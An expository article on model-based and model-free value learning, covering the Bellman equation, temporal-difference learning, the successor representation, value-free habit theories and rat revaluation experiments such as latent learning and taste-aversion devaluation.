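# Model-based and model-free value learning in animals, people and artificial agents

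## Reward, value and two ways to estimate value

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, such as a rat, a person or a computer program, can learn what to do from the consequences of its own behaviour. The field draws on psychology, where researchers have long studied how food and shocks shape what animals do, and on engineering, where controlling robots and refineries poses much the same problem. Its central quantity is value, an estimate of future reward. An agent with good estimates can seek good outcomes and avoid bad ones, even when they are many steps away.

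An agent can estimate value in two broad ways. In model-free learning, it typically stores a number for each situation or action and adjusts that number whenever things go better or worse than expected. In model-based evaluation, it calculates the number when it makes a choice, using its knowledge of what leads to what. The two methods often give the same answer, but they give different answers when the agent has learned that something has changed and has not yet acted on the change. Many experiments that try to distinguish the two methods test the agent at that point.

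Here, "value" means a forecast of reward. It is unrelated to moral or personal values such as honesty or loyalty, so an unlocked window may have a high value for a burglar.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

A state is the situation the agent is in, such as a junction in a maze, a position on a chessboard or a tone sounding in a cage. An action is something the agent can do there. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of how animals and people choose, describes the typical problem as also having transitions, which determine what state follows (perhaps by chance) when the agent acts, and utilities, which measure the immediate worth of a state. Most researchers call utility reward. This signal is a single number, positive if an immediate outcome is good for the learner and negative if it is bad. Reward depends on the learner as well as on what it receives. Water is worth more to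 a thirsty animal, for example, so an experimenter can change what an outcome is worth without changing the outcome itself.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It may be fixed (at the junction, always go left) or partly random (go left nine times in ten).

The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from there on, with later reward usually counting for less. If R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it and so on, the quantity to forecast is

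R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next step, as 9 on the step after and as 8.1 on the one after that. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the task has no natural end: a reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

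A state that brings no reward, such as queuing outside a good bakery, can still have a high value because of what follows it. Values can also be negative. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* gives the example of a stimulus that comes before an electric shock, which has a negative value as a state, and of pressing a button that brings the shock, which has a negative value as an action. A value function assigns values to states, or to actions in a state. It can be a table, a neural network or a calculation that the agent carries out afresh each time.

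### The Bellman equation

The value of a state depends on the values of the states that come after it. The mathematician Richard Bellman built his method of dynamic programming on this fact in the 1950s, and the equation that expresses it carries his name:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) × ( R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) )

Here s is the current state, a is an action and s′ is a possible next state. π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks a in s, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that s′ follows, and R(s,a,s′) is the reward for that transition. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible actions and next states. Without the average over actions, the same expression gives the value of taking a in s, usually written Q(s,a).

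Suppose a learner at a junction can go left or right. Going left leads to room A with probability 0.8 and to room B with probability 0.2. Going right reverses these probabilities. Room A is worth 10 and room B is worth 2, and the trial ends in whichever room the learner reaches, so no later rewards need discounting. The value of left is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and the value of right is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. The value of the junction depends on the policy. It is 6 for a learner that tosses a coin and 8.4 for one that always goes left. Replacing the average over actions with the maximum gives the value under the best possible policy.

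For a problem with n states, the Bellman equation is a system of n equations in n unknowns. An agent that knew all the probabilities and rewards could in principle solve it, but few agents know that much. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, identify several of the assumptions behind the equation: that the present state contains everything relevant to what comes next, that the agent can observe that state in full, that discounting follows the fixed factor γ at every step, and that the agent is indifferent to risk, so that a sure 5 is as good as an even chance of 10 or nothing. Researchers have challenged these assumptions for living animals. Where the assumptions fail, Fox and Loewenstein argue, value in the classical sense does not exist, although more general notions of it may take its place. So when an animal's choices fit neither method well, the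 reason may be these assumptions, which both methods usually share.

### Learning values from prediction errors

An agent that does not know the probabilities can still learn values by taking samples of what happens. The leading method is temporal-difference learning, for which Richard Sutton published the first formal results in 1988. Its update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α × ( r + γV(s′) − V(s) )

The agent is in state s with a stored estimate V(s). It acts, receives a reward r and arrives in s′, for which it also has a stored estimate. It adds the reward to the discounted estimate for s′ to get a newer estimate of the value of s. The prediction error, the whole expression in the outer brackets, is this newer estimate minus V(s). The agent then moves V(s) a fraction α (alpha, the learning rate) of the way toward the newer estimate. It does not need to know how probable s′ was, because more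 probable states occur more often and so affect the estimate more often.

Suppose a light follows a bell, and food worth 10 follows the light, with γ at 0.9, α at 0.5 and all values starting at 0. On the first trial, the light's value rises to 5, but the bell's stays at 0 because the light was still worth nothing when it followed the bell. On the second trial, the bell's value rises to 2.25 because the light is now worth 5, and the light's value then rises to 7.5. On the third trial, the bell's value reaches 4.5 and the light's reaches 8.75. With more trials, they settle at 9 for the bell and 10 for the light. Value spreads backward from the food to the light and then to the bell, even though food never directly follows the bell.

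This is Pavlovian learning, in which a cue comes to predict an outcome whatever the animal does. In instrumental learning, the animal learns that an action produces an outcome. The same rule covers this case if the agent stores a value for each action in each state. At the junction, with a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value of going left hovers around 8.4. From 8.4, a visit to A raises the value by 0.16 and a visit to B lowers it by 0.64. These changes cancel on average because visits to A are four times as frequent.

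The alternative is to wait for the full outcome before learning anything, as Monte Carlo methods do. A commuter might expect to be home in 30 minutes but, after 25 minutes, be stuck in a traffic jam and expect another 25. A temporal-difference learner can start moving the original forecast from 30 toward 50 minutes while still in the jam, whereas a Monte Carlo learner can correct it only on reaching home. Although temporal-difference learning updates one guess from another, mathematicians have proved that, for a fixed policy and a table of values, its estimates converge on the true values, provided the agent keeps visiting every state and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way.

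### Actor and critic

Some agents have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates value. Both learn from the same prediction error, which is computed using the critic's estimates. Suppose the actor at the junction begins by choosing left and right equally often, and the critic has settled on the matching value of 6. If the actor goes left and reaches A, the error is 10 − 6 = +4, so left becomes more probable next time and the critic's estimate for the junction rises a little. One time in five, left leads to B instead. The error is then −4, and left becomes less probable even though it is the better choice. The average error is +2.4 for left and −2.4 for right, so the actor comes to favour left. As it does, the critic's estimate rises toward 8.4 and the average error for left falls toward zero.

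An actor can also learn without a lasting critic. Policy-gradient methods keep no table of values and adjust the policy directly, and several researchers have recommended them as accounts of behaviour that do away with value. Fox and Loewenstein think this is a mistake. The basic result behind these methods is

∇J = E( Q(s,a) × ∇ log π(a|s) )

where J is the discounted reward that the policy earns on average, ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the policy's adjustable numbers, and E is an average over the states and actions the agent meets. The value of an action sets how strongly learning should favour it, so something has to supply Q(s,a). In REINFORCE, a well-known method of this type, that something is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed the action on one particular run, which the agent uses for the update and then discards. The immediate reward alone will not do,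 since it generally leads to a worse policy. The exception is the one-step choice task that researchers call a bandit, where expected reward and value are the same thing. Because bandits are so common in laboratories, it is easy to come away thinking that reward alone does the teaching.

On this view, every reinforcement learner has an actor and a critic in a broad sense. A policy-gradient learner has a lasting actor and a temporary critic, while a learner that stores only values has a lasting critic and uses those values to choose its actions. REINFORCE has to store a whole run before it can learn from it, whereas a temporal-difference learner can update after every step without keeping the earlier ones. Fox and Loewenstein acknowledge that some variants never represent value directly, though a mathematical transformation can still recover it from what they store. Their argument concerns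 what learning requires and does not show that any brain keeps a lasting table of values.

### Looking ahead with an environment model

Model-based evaluation uses an environment model, which is knowledge of which states follow which actions and what reward they bring. To evaluate going left at the junction, the agent multiplies the probability of reaching each room by that room's current value and adds the products: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. The same calculation for right gives 3.6, so the agent goes left. If the rooms led to further rooms, the agent would repeat the calculation for each one, working back from the farthest rooms and discounting at each step.

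Looking ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of branches multiplies with each step. With two actions and two possible results for each, there are four branches after one step and more than a million after ten. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* illustrates this with chess, where looking ahead makes accurate use of what the agent knows, but no supercomputer can follow every line of play to the end of the game. Practical planners stop early and use a stored estimate of the value from there on, so they already combine the two methods.

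A learner with stored values skips all this and just looks up two numbers and picks the larger. It also needs less memory, since a table of values for 1,000 states has 1,000 entries, while a full table of the transitions among them has a million for each action. According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, researchers widely believe that the brain relies in part on such "cached" estimates for this reason. A learner with stored values also can't be misled by a wrong environment model, because it doesn't use one. If someone swapped the rooms overnight, an agent whose environment model still had A on the left would keep choosing the wrong door by look-ahead until experience corrected the model. The learner with stored values would also be wrong at first.

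### When an outcome changes

Now suppose the worth of room A falls from 10 to −5. An experimenter places the learner directly in A, so it finds out about the change without walking there from the junction.

The model-based learner replaces one entry in its environment model. The next time it is at the junction, it calculates 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 2 = −3.6 for left and 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.6 for right. It goes right, even though it has never reached the new outcome by going left.

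The model-free learner's stored values for left and right are still 8.4 and 3.6, because it updates only the value of the action it has just taken, and it has taken neither since the change. If it also keeps a value for being in room A, that value may already have dropped, but the learner does not use it to choose between left and right. So it goes left. With a learning rate of 0.1, and with every left choice reaching A, the values change as follows.

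| Left choices since the change | Stored value of left | Stored value of right | Computed value of left | Computed value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.40 | 3.60 | −3.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 7.06 | 3.60 | −3.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 5.85 | 3.60 | −3.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 4.77 | 3.60 | −3.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3.79 | 3.60 | −3.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2.91 | 3.60 | −3.60 | 0.60 |

The stored value of left falls below that of right only after the fifth bad trip. The chance of five trips to A in a row is about one in three, but the count does not depend much on that run. Averaged over many learners that keep going left, some of which reach B now and then, the stored value of left after five choices is about 3.49, still just under the 3.6 stored for right. The stored value of right is also out of date. Once the learner switches, six trips to the right that all end in B lower it to 2.85, which sends the learner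 back to the left.

Model-free estimation takes less computation, but model-based estimation adapts more easily to change. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* states that after a local change, a model-based agent needs only a little new experience, while a model-free agent has to relearn its entire value function. The contrast is broadly right but overstated, since states from which the agent never reaches the changed place can keep their old values. The same review notes that people tend to use the model-free method when mental resources are scarce or when accuracy brings little reward. This is sensible in a stable world, where the model-based calculation would mostly return the value already stored.

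### The logic of the revaluation test

A revaluation test has the same design as the two-room story. The learner first learns which action leads to which outcome. The experimenter then changes what one outcome is worth, separately from the action, and lets the learner choose again before it has experienced the action and the changed outcome together. If the outcome's worth falls, the test is called a devaluation test. A learner that changes its behaviour on the first choice must have connected the action to the outcome and the outcome to its present worth. A learner that carries on as before behaves as a learner with stored values would. Psychologists call a response a habit if a situation triggers it and it persists when its outcome is no longer wanted. Stored values are one possible explanation of habits.

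A switch distinguishes the two methods only if the learner has not yet experienced the new outcome by taking the old action. Had the learning rate in the example been 0.5, a single bad trip would have lowered the stored value of left from 8.4 to 1.7, and the model-free learner would have switched on its second choice. Experimenters therefore usually withhold the outcome during the test.

To distinguish the two learners by their choices, the change must also alter which option is best. In the two rooms, left is better than right whenever A is worth more than B. If A had fallen from 10 to 5, the model-based learner would have recalculated 4.4 for left and 2.6 for right and still gone left, so an observer who recorded only its choices could have mistaken it for a model-free learner. Changing every outcome in the same way doesn't help either. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*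 notes that multiplying all rewards by the same positive factor, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best policy unchanged, so stored values can serve an animal well across many bodily states. They can fail when one outcome's worth changes relative to the rest. A change in bodily state alters the worth of the outcome immediately, but the stored value of a cue for that outcome does not change until the animal encounters the outcome again.

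A switch on the first choice is strong evidence that the learner does not rely purely on stored action values. It is weaker evidence that the learner looks ahead step by step when choosing, because it could have revised its stored values beforehand by imagining trips it never took, or it could store other information that lets it recalculate values quickly. A failure to switch is even harder to interpret, because the learner may not have noticed the change, or may have noticed it but failed to recognise the junction as the way to A. A careful experimenter therefore checks separately that the learner has stopped wanting the outcome.

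### What "model-free" leaves open

"Model-free" describes learning in which an agent acquires its values or policy from experienced outcomes, without using a model of the environment. If the agent stores what it learns in a table, the learning method also determines how it chooses, because a table can only return its stored entries. Training adjusts a neural network's connections, but the network may carry out a long computation between input and output, and the training method does not determine what that computation is.

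*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, by a model-free method. The agent's internal activity nevertheless contained plans that predicted the long-term effects of its actions, and intervening on those plans changed its behaviour.

Far-sighted behaviour does not show that an agent is looking ahead. A noughts-and-crosses program that learns a value for each position by temporal differences can come to set traps several moves deep for a careless opponent, without representing how that opponent plays or searching through future moves. It can do this because the stored value of each position already reflects how earlier games turned out from there.

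Even the revaluation test can be ambiguous here. A model-free method could train a network on thousands of versions of the two-room task, with each room's current worth displayed at the junction. When A drops to −5, such a network could go right immediately, without further training. It might have learned to multiply probabilities by outcomes, or to go toward whichever room shows the larger number. Both rules always give the same answer in this task, so we could not tell from the choices alone which one the network was using.

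## How the two methods might share control, and theories without stored values

An animal that stores values and can also look ahead will sometimes get two different answers. In the two-room example, after room A drops to −5, the stored values favour going left, but looking ahead favours going right. Some theorists think the two methods compete for control. Others think that one method trains the other, or that animals use something in between. Still others doubt that animals store values at all and explain habits by repetition.

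### Competition

In the best-known proposal, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan suggested in 2005 that the brain runs both methods side by side, tracks how uncertain each method's estimate is, and acts on the less uncertain estimate.

Early in training, this favours looking ahead, because stored values take many trials to settle. In the earlier example of a bell, a light and food, the bell had reached only half its final value after three trials. A learner with an environment model could work out after a single trial that the bell leads to food, because the light follows the bell and the food follows the light. But Daw, Niv and Dayan assumed that every step of this calculation adds some noise, which practice does not remove. After enough training, the stored values therefore become more certain than the results of looking ahead, and they take over. The animal then has a habit, and it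 fails a revaluation test that it would have passed a few weeks before. The theory also predicts that an action one step from the food should take longer to become a habit than an action several steps away, because a shorter calculation adds less noise.

Tracking uncertainty properly takes a lot of computation, and later models use a simpler measure. In *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020) give each method more weight the smaller its recent prediction errors have been. Other researchers have fitted a similar scheme to people learning to avoid pain. Geerts and colleagues pair a model-free learner, which they assign to part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, with a predictive map of places in the hippocampus. In one simulation, an agent walked along a track of five states and found a reward at the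 end on four runs in five. It had already explored the track, so the map's errors were small from the start, while the errors about reward were large. As the reward errors shrank, the model-free learner gained influence.

The same model reproduces a well-known experiment with rats in a plus-shaped maze. The rats learned to run from one arm to food in another, and the experimenters then started them from the opposite arm. Early in training, most rats ran to the place where the food had been. After long training, they repeated the turn they had learned, which now took them to the wrong arm. Inactivating part of the striatum with an anaesthetic prevented this shift. In the simulation, falling errors were not enough to produce the shift. Geerts and colleagues also gave their agent a preference for the method that needed less computation, so the model-free learner took over once its reliability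 had caught up. Long training may therefore produce habits as much because they save effort as because the model-free learner becomes more certain.

### Cooperation

Richard Sutton's Dyna, introduced around 1990, uses the environment model to train the stored values. A Dyna agent updates its values from real experience by temporal differences and also records what followed each action. Between real steps, it picks a state and an action from memory, uses its environment model to predict what would happen, and applies the same update to the predicted result. To choose an action, it only looks up the stored values.

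In the two-room example, with a learning rate of 0.1, the agent learns that A is now worth −5 and then rests, imagining going left and going right equally often. After eight imagined trips each way, the stored value of left has fallen on average from 8.4 to 1.57, and the stored value of right from 3.6 to 1.89. On its first real visit to the junction, the agent goes right. It has passed the revaluation test using only stored values, but an observer who saw only the choice would think it had looked ahead. After only five imagined trips each way, it would probably have gone left. So under Dyna, performance should depend on the time available between the change and the test, and on whether the agent rehearses the relevant route.

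*Hierarchical Action Control*, a paper arguing that goal-directed actions and habits work together, likens this process to rehearsal or the consolidation of memories. It notes that the cooperation in Dyna happens during learning, and proposes that cooperation also happens during action, when the animal evaluates and chooses whole sequences of movements as well as single ones. For example, someone may look ahead when deciding to tie a shoelace, then make the individual loops and pulls without evaluating each one. On this account, developed by Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine, a habit is a packaged sequence, and model-free values may be unnecessary. In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) designed two experiments to distinguish packaged sequences from model-free choice. They found signs of both in the same people, who planned with packaged sequences and also chose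 single actions in a model-free way.

### The successor representation

Peter Dayan described a method between the two in 1993. An agent with a successor representation stores, for each state, how often it expects to visit every other state from there on, with later visits counting for less. It stores rewards separately and combines the two when it needs a value:

M(s,s′) = E( Σₜ γᵗ × I(sₜ = s′) )

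V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s,s′) × R(s′)

In the first line, sₜ is the state the agent is in t steps after leaving s, and I is 1 if that state is s′ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by γᵗ discounts later visits, and E averages over the paths the agent might take under its present policy. M(s,s′) is therefore a discounted count of expected visits to s′. In the second line, the agent multiplies each count by the reward R(s′) that it currently expects in s′ and adds up the products.

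The agent can learn M by temporal differences, using visits to states instead of rewards in the update. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out, choices that seem model-based could therefore come from the same sort of learning that produces model-free ones. The agent has to store an entry in M for every pair of states, but it never has to search a branching tree.

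Suppose picture 1 leads to picture 3 and then to picture 5, which brings 10 points, while picture 2 leads to picture 4 and then to picture 6, which brings 1 point. With no discounting, the agent has learned to expect one visit to picture 5 from picture 1 and one visit to picture 6 from picture 2, so it values pictures 1 and 2 at 10 and 1. Now the two rewards swap, and the agent learns this by seeing only the later pictures. It changes two entries in its list of rewards, and the next time it evaluates picture 1 it gets 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1. It now correctly prefers picture 2, which it values at 10.

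Suppose instead that the rewards stay the same and the links swap, so that 3 now leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. The agent again sees only the later pictures. It corrects its expectations for pictures 3 and 4, but its entry for picture 1 still includes a visit to 5, because it has not started from picture 1 since the change. It therefore still values picture 1 at 10, although the true value is now 1. A look-ahead agent would get both cases right by following the links one at a time, while a purely model-free agent would get both wrong.

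### The test in people

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) ran this comparison on people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. In their first experiment, they analysed 58 participants, who each played 20 games. In every game, participants watched two sequences of three pictures and rated which first picture they preferred. They then saw only the middle and last pictures. The rewards had swapped in eight games, the links had swapped in another eight, and nothing had changed in the other four. Participants then rated the first pictures again.

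Participants changed their preference more after a swap of rewards than after a swap of links (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). They still changed it far more after a swap of links than in the control games (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001), and they took longer to answer after a swap of links than after a swap of rewards. The successor representation on its own predicts no change after the links swap, and looking ahead on its own predicts equal changes in both cases, so neither fits the results. A mixture of the two methods does fit, and people might have answered more slowly when they fell back on looking ahead.

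The same pattern would appear if people were simply worse at learning links than at learning rewards, so the second experiment addressed this possibility. Momennejad and colleagues had people steer a character through the rooms of a castle, and analysed data from 88 of the 115 they recruited. In an extra condition, a large new reward appeared in one of the final rooms, which changed the best move from an earlier room. Participants had to learn only about a reward, but an agent with a successor representation should still fail, because the expected visits it has stored for the first room assume the old move.

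Participants' odds of switching their first choice were about 2.2 times as high after an ordinary change of reward as after a change of links, and about 1.9 times as high as in the extra condition. The odds after a change of links and in the extra condition did not differ reliably (p = 0.58), which counts against the idea that people are just slow to learn links.

This is good evidence that people don't rely on flawless look-ahead. It is weaker evidence for the successor representation, because an agent that rehearsed imagined routes but had too little time might also adapt incompletely. The mixture model also had one more adjustable parameter than either pure model. It is also unclear how people would acquire a successor representation. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* notes that researchers have often assumed that people learn it by temporal differences,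 without knowing whether they do.

The result also limits what older experiments can show. Tests that change only rewards can rule out a purely model-free learner, but they cannot distinguish an animal that uses a successor representation from one that looks ahead.

### Habits without values

All the theories so far, except that of Dezfouli and Balleine, attribute habits to stored values or at least allow such values a role. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, propose that animals form a habit by strengthening whatever action they have just taken, without recording how it turned out. Edward Thorndike's earlier "law of exercise" similarly held that merely performing an action makes it more likely to happen again. In a book chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues object that identifying habits with model-free learning conflicts with this tradition, in which habits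 grow through repetition whether or not a reward follows. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* similarly objects that model-free learning depends entirely on the value of outcomes, while habits are supposed to be insensitive to them.

*Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives a simple version of such a rule for two actions:

H(chosen) ← H(chosen) + α × ( 1 − H(chosen) )

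H(other) ← H(other) + α × ( 0 − H(other) )

H is the strength of the habit and α is again a learning rate. The update has no reward term. If both strengths start at 0.5 and α is 0.1, ten left turns in a row raise the strength of the left habit to 0.83 and lower that of the right to 0.17, regardless of what the learner found in the rooms.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig show that their model reproduces several known features of habits. Animals with a habit keep responding when they no longer want the outcome, and also when responding becomes pointless, for example because food arrives whether or not they press the lever. Some schedules of reward produce habits faster than others. People and animals also repeat recent choices in many tasks where repetition has no benefit, which would be odd if every choice followed from value but is what the model's rule would produce.

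A stored value and a value-free habit can produce the same behavior in a revaluation test, because neither changes until the animal acts again. Their effects should differ if the animal then experiences the bad outcome. In the two rooms, five bad trips in a row lowered the stored value of left below that of right, but the same trips strengthen the habit of going left from 0.83 to 0.90. Such a habit can weaken only if some other process makes the animal choose differently.

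The theory also needs another process to get started, since the rule would entrench a bad action as readily as a good one. It therefore removes value from habits but not from behaviour as a whole. Some recent evidence supports the role of repetition. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports, from computational modelling, that people learned habitual action sequences through repetition only, and that habit strength varied with the number of repetitions.

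### Working memory and habit

If habits ignore outcomes, people must learn from them in some other way. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, argues that in simple tasks they do so mostly with working memory, the short-lived store a person might use to hold a phone number. She reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants, including children, healthy adults and people with schizophrenia.

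In six of the datasets, participants learned which of three keys was correct for each of several pictures. The feedback was always truthful, and the correct key for each picture never changed within a block. The number of pictures varied between blocks, from two to six. Working memory holds only a few items, so participants should rely mostly on it with two pictures and much less with six. Whatever slower process takes over should be easier to detect with more pictures.

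Collins examined which mistakes people made. Each picture has two wrong keys. A person who learns values should come to avoid the wrong key they have tried more often, so new mistakes should tend to fall on the other one. People showed this tendency when there were few pictures. With six pictures, it disappeared in four of the five datasets that included blocks of that size. In two datasets it reversed late in learning, with people repeating the wrong key they had pressed more often. Carelessness can't explain this, because enough random error to hide the tendency would also have made people much worse at the task than they were.

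She then compared models in which each choice is a mixture of two processes:

π(a|s) = ρ × π_memory(a|s) + (1 − ρ) × π_slow(a|s)

Here ρ is the weight on working memory, which falls once there are more pictures than the person can hold. Someone who can hold three gives memory half as much weight with six pictures as with three. The memory process stores a correct answer after one trial and then gradually forgets it. Researchers disagree about the slow process. In one family of models, it learns values, so with a learning rate of 0.1, pressing a wrong key lowers that key's value from 0.33 to 0.30. In the other family, it forms habits, so pressing the same wrong key raises that key's strength from 0.33 to 0.40.

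The models with a habit fitted best in all six datasets on the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable parameters. The best model had seven parameters and its main rivals had six or seven, so extra flexibility does not explain its better fit. Collins also tried value learners that ignored mistakes altogether. These failed too, because with six pictures working memory still helps people avoid some errors, and the slow process has to push in the opposite direction to cancel this out. A mixture of memory and habit also fitted best in the seventh dataset, where 34 people received unreliable feedback, which should make averaging over many trials more useful.

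Researchers could have mistaken a habit for value learning because the two are hard to tell apart in a task with only two options. Collins simulated a choice between two options that were rewarded with different probabilities. An agent using habit alone performed at chance. When a simple memory of the last outcome also guided its choices, the agent picked the better option more often, so its habit came to favor that option, and the result looked much like a policy learned from values.

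The evidence against value learning is strong for this task, but the task is narrow. Each key press has an immediate consequence, so the task does not require carrying value back from a later state to an earlier one, which is the problem that temporal-difference learning solves. Collins also tested a model that combined working memory, habit and value learning. It fitted the data worse than the model with only memory and habit, but it could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, so she does not rule out value learning under other conditions. When people are tested much later and without feedback, once working memory can no longer help, their choices agree with standard accounts of value learning. Collins also notes that some dopamine signals in the striatum resemble her habit process.

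Other recent modelling supports the memory half of her account more clearly than the habit half. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a computer-generated model of a task in which people chose among four keys to earn 1 to 100 points. The model essentially replaced the chosen key's old value with the latest reward, but it moved the values of the other three keys gradually toward an average of recent rewards.

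### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient theories still use rewards but do not include a lasting table of values. Their supporters find them simpler. Critics of value-based theories doubt that the brain converts everything into a common currency, and the evidence that neurons represent value is weaker than researchers once thought. Learning which of two actions is better is also often much easier than learning by how much.

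Fox and Loewenstein reply that such a learner needs values to learn, though not to act. In the policy-gradient equation given earlier, ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change that would raise the probability of action a in state s, and the value Q(s,a) sets how far to move in that direction.

Suppose a single adjustable number sets the learner's probability p of going left at the junction, through the usual S-shaped curve. Each choice changes that number by Q × (1 − p) if the learner goes left and by Q × (−p) if it goes right, where Q is 8.4 for left and 3.6 for right. At p = 0.5, the average change is 0.5 × 8.4 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 3.6 × 0.5 = 1.2, so the learner becomes more likely to go left. If the food comes only after a further step inside the room and the immediate reward is used instead of Q, both turns earn 0, the average change is 0, and the learner never improves.

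The same calculation shows how a policy-gradient learner could acquire something like a habit. The average change is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two values, which is −4.2 after A drops to −5. A learner that goes left half the time therefore changes by −1.05, while one that has learned to go left 99 times in 100 changes by only −0.04. The second learner would take far longer to stop going left, even though it gets bad results on nearly every trip.

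Fox and Loewenstein also question whether these theories are simpler. A policy-gradient model may need fewer adjustable numbers to fit an animal's choices, but counting only those numbers ignores the memory needed to store whole runs.

The reply does not apply to a habit that grows by repetition, because the rule for that habit contains no Q. But such a habit cannot find good actions alone, and in Collins's model remembered outcomes guide it. In her one-step task, remembering an outcome amounts to estimating a value. To handle a longer task, her account would need a way to credit an action with later rewards, which it does not yet have.

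Fox and Loewenstein argue that the debate over which algorithm the brain uses distracts from the assumptions that all these algorithms share. One of these is exponential discounting, which applies the same factor γ at every step. Suppose instead that an animal divides each reward by one plus the delay in days. It is offered 6 units of food on day 5 or 10 units on day 6. On day 0 the offers are worth 6/6 = 1 and 10/7 = 1.43, so it plans to wait for the larger one. On day 5 they are worth 6 and 10/2 = 5, so it takes the smaller one. The Bellman equation needs a single value for day 5, but no single value can fit both the animal's plan and its later choice.

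Similarly, a bird may need a certain total of food to survive the night. The value of the next berry then depends on how much the bird has already eaten, so the value of a day's foraging is not a sum of separate rewards. A policy-gradient learner could still learn in this case if it could judge how well the whole day went. Fox and Loewenstein therefore recommend asking what kind of value an animal's behaviour implies, including whether the animal learns from single steps or from whole runs.

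### What each theory predicts

The table assumes that the learner finds out about each change without repeating its original first choice, as in a revaluation test. "Overtraining" means training that continues long after the learner has mastered the task.

| Theory | When rewards change | When transitions change | After overtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values only | No change until it acts again | No change until it acts again | Still no change until it acts again |
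| Looking ahead only | Adapts at once | Adapts at once | Still adapts |
| Competition by uncertainty | Adapts early in training | Adapts early in training | Stops adapting to either change |
| Dyna | Adapts after enough rehearsal | Adapts after enough rehearsal | Still adapts, given rehearsal |
| Successor representation only | Adapts at once | No change until it retraces the route | Same as before |
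| Successor representation with looking ahead | Adapts | Adapts partly | Depends on how the mixture shifts |
| Habit without values, alongside a goal-directed process | Adapts while the habit is weak | Adapts while the habit is weak | Persists, more so with more repetitions |
| Working memory and habit | No change until it tries the action again, then quick if there are few items to remember | No clear prediction, as the task has one step | Habit strengthens, including any repeated errors |
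| Policy gradient | No change until it acts again | No change until it acts again | Slower to reverse, as the choice is nearly certain |

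## Animal experiments that change what an outcome is worth

Much of the evidence about whether animals look ahead comes from revaluation tests on rats that have learned to run through a maze or press a lever. In some experiments, the rats behaved as if they knew what outcome their actions led to and what it was now worth, but in others that look very similar, they did not.

### Learning a maze without food

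In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 T-shaped junctions, once a day for 17 days. The first group found food at the end every day, the second never did, and the third found food only from day 11 onward. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure that uses their data, shows that the first group made steadily fewer errors, while the second improved only a little. Until day 11, the third group performed much like the second. On day 12, after one meal in the maze, it did as well as the first, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had already learned the layout but had had no reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

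Simple temporal-difference learning is too slow to explain the result. Value would spread back by only one junction per run, so the value of the first junction would not change until the fourteenth run with food, and these rats had only seven. A rat with an environment model needs to learn only that there is now food at the end.

It is less clear whether the rats looked ahead step by step. A rat that learned from whole runs could have credited every turn it made on day 11, although it would have credited its wrong turns too. A rat that rehearsed imagined runs, as a Dyna agent does, had a full day to do so. A rat with a successor representation would only have needed to record the new reward at the end of the maze. The rats without food also improved slightly, so reaching the end may have been mildly rewarding, perhaps because it got them out of the maze. In that case, their stored values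 may already have favoured the right turns, with the food only motivating them to act on those values.

Gonzalez and Diamond did a more direct test in 1960. Their rats first ran down an alley to an empty box. The experimenters later put them straight into the same box when it held food. Back in the alley, the rats ran to the box quickly, although they had never found food by running there. Stored values for running can't explain this. But an alley offers no choice of route, and a rat might run faster just because it was excited to be near the food again.

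### Making a food unpleasant

Excitement is less of a problem when the outcome loses value, because an excited rat should do more. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported the first result of this type with a lever. They trained hungry rats to press for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then removed the lever and made some rats ill after eating the food they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free food, so that each group developed an aversion to that food. When they returned the lever, pressing it no longer produced food. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food.

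The free food makes this result convincing. All the rats had been ill and had lost their taste for a food, so neither sickness nor a dislike of the cage explains why one group pressed the lever less. Those rats must have connected the lever with a particular food.

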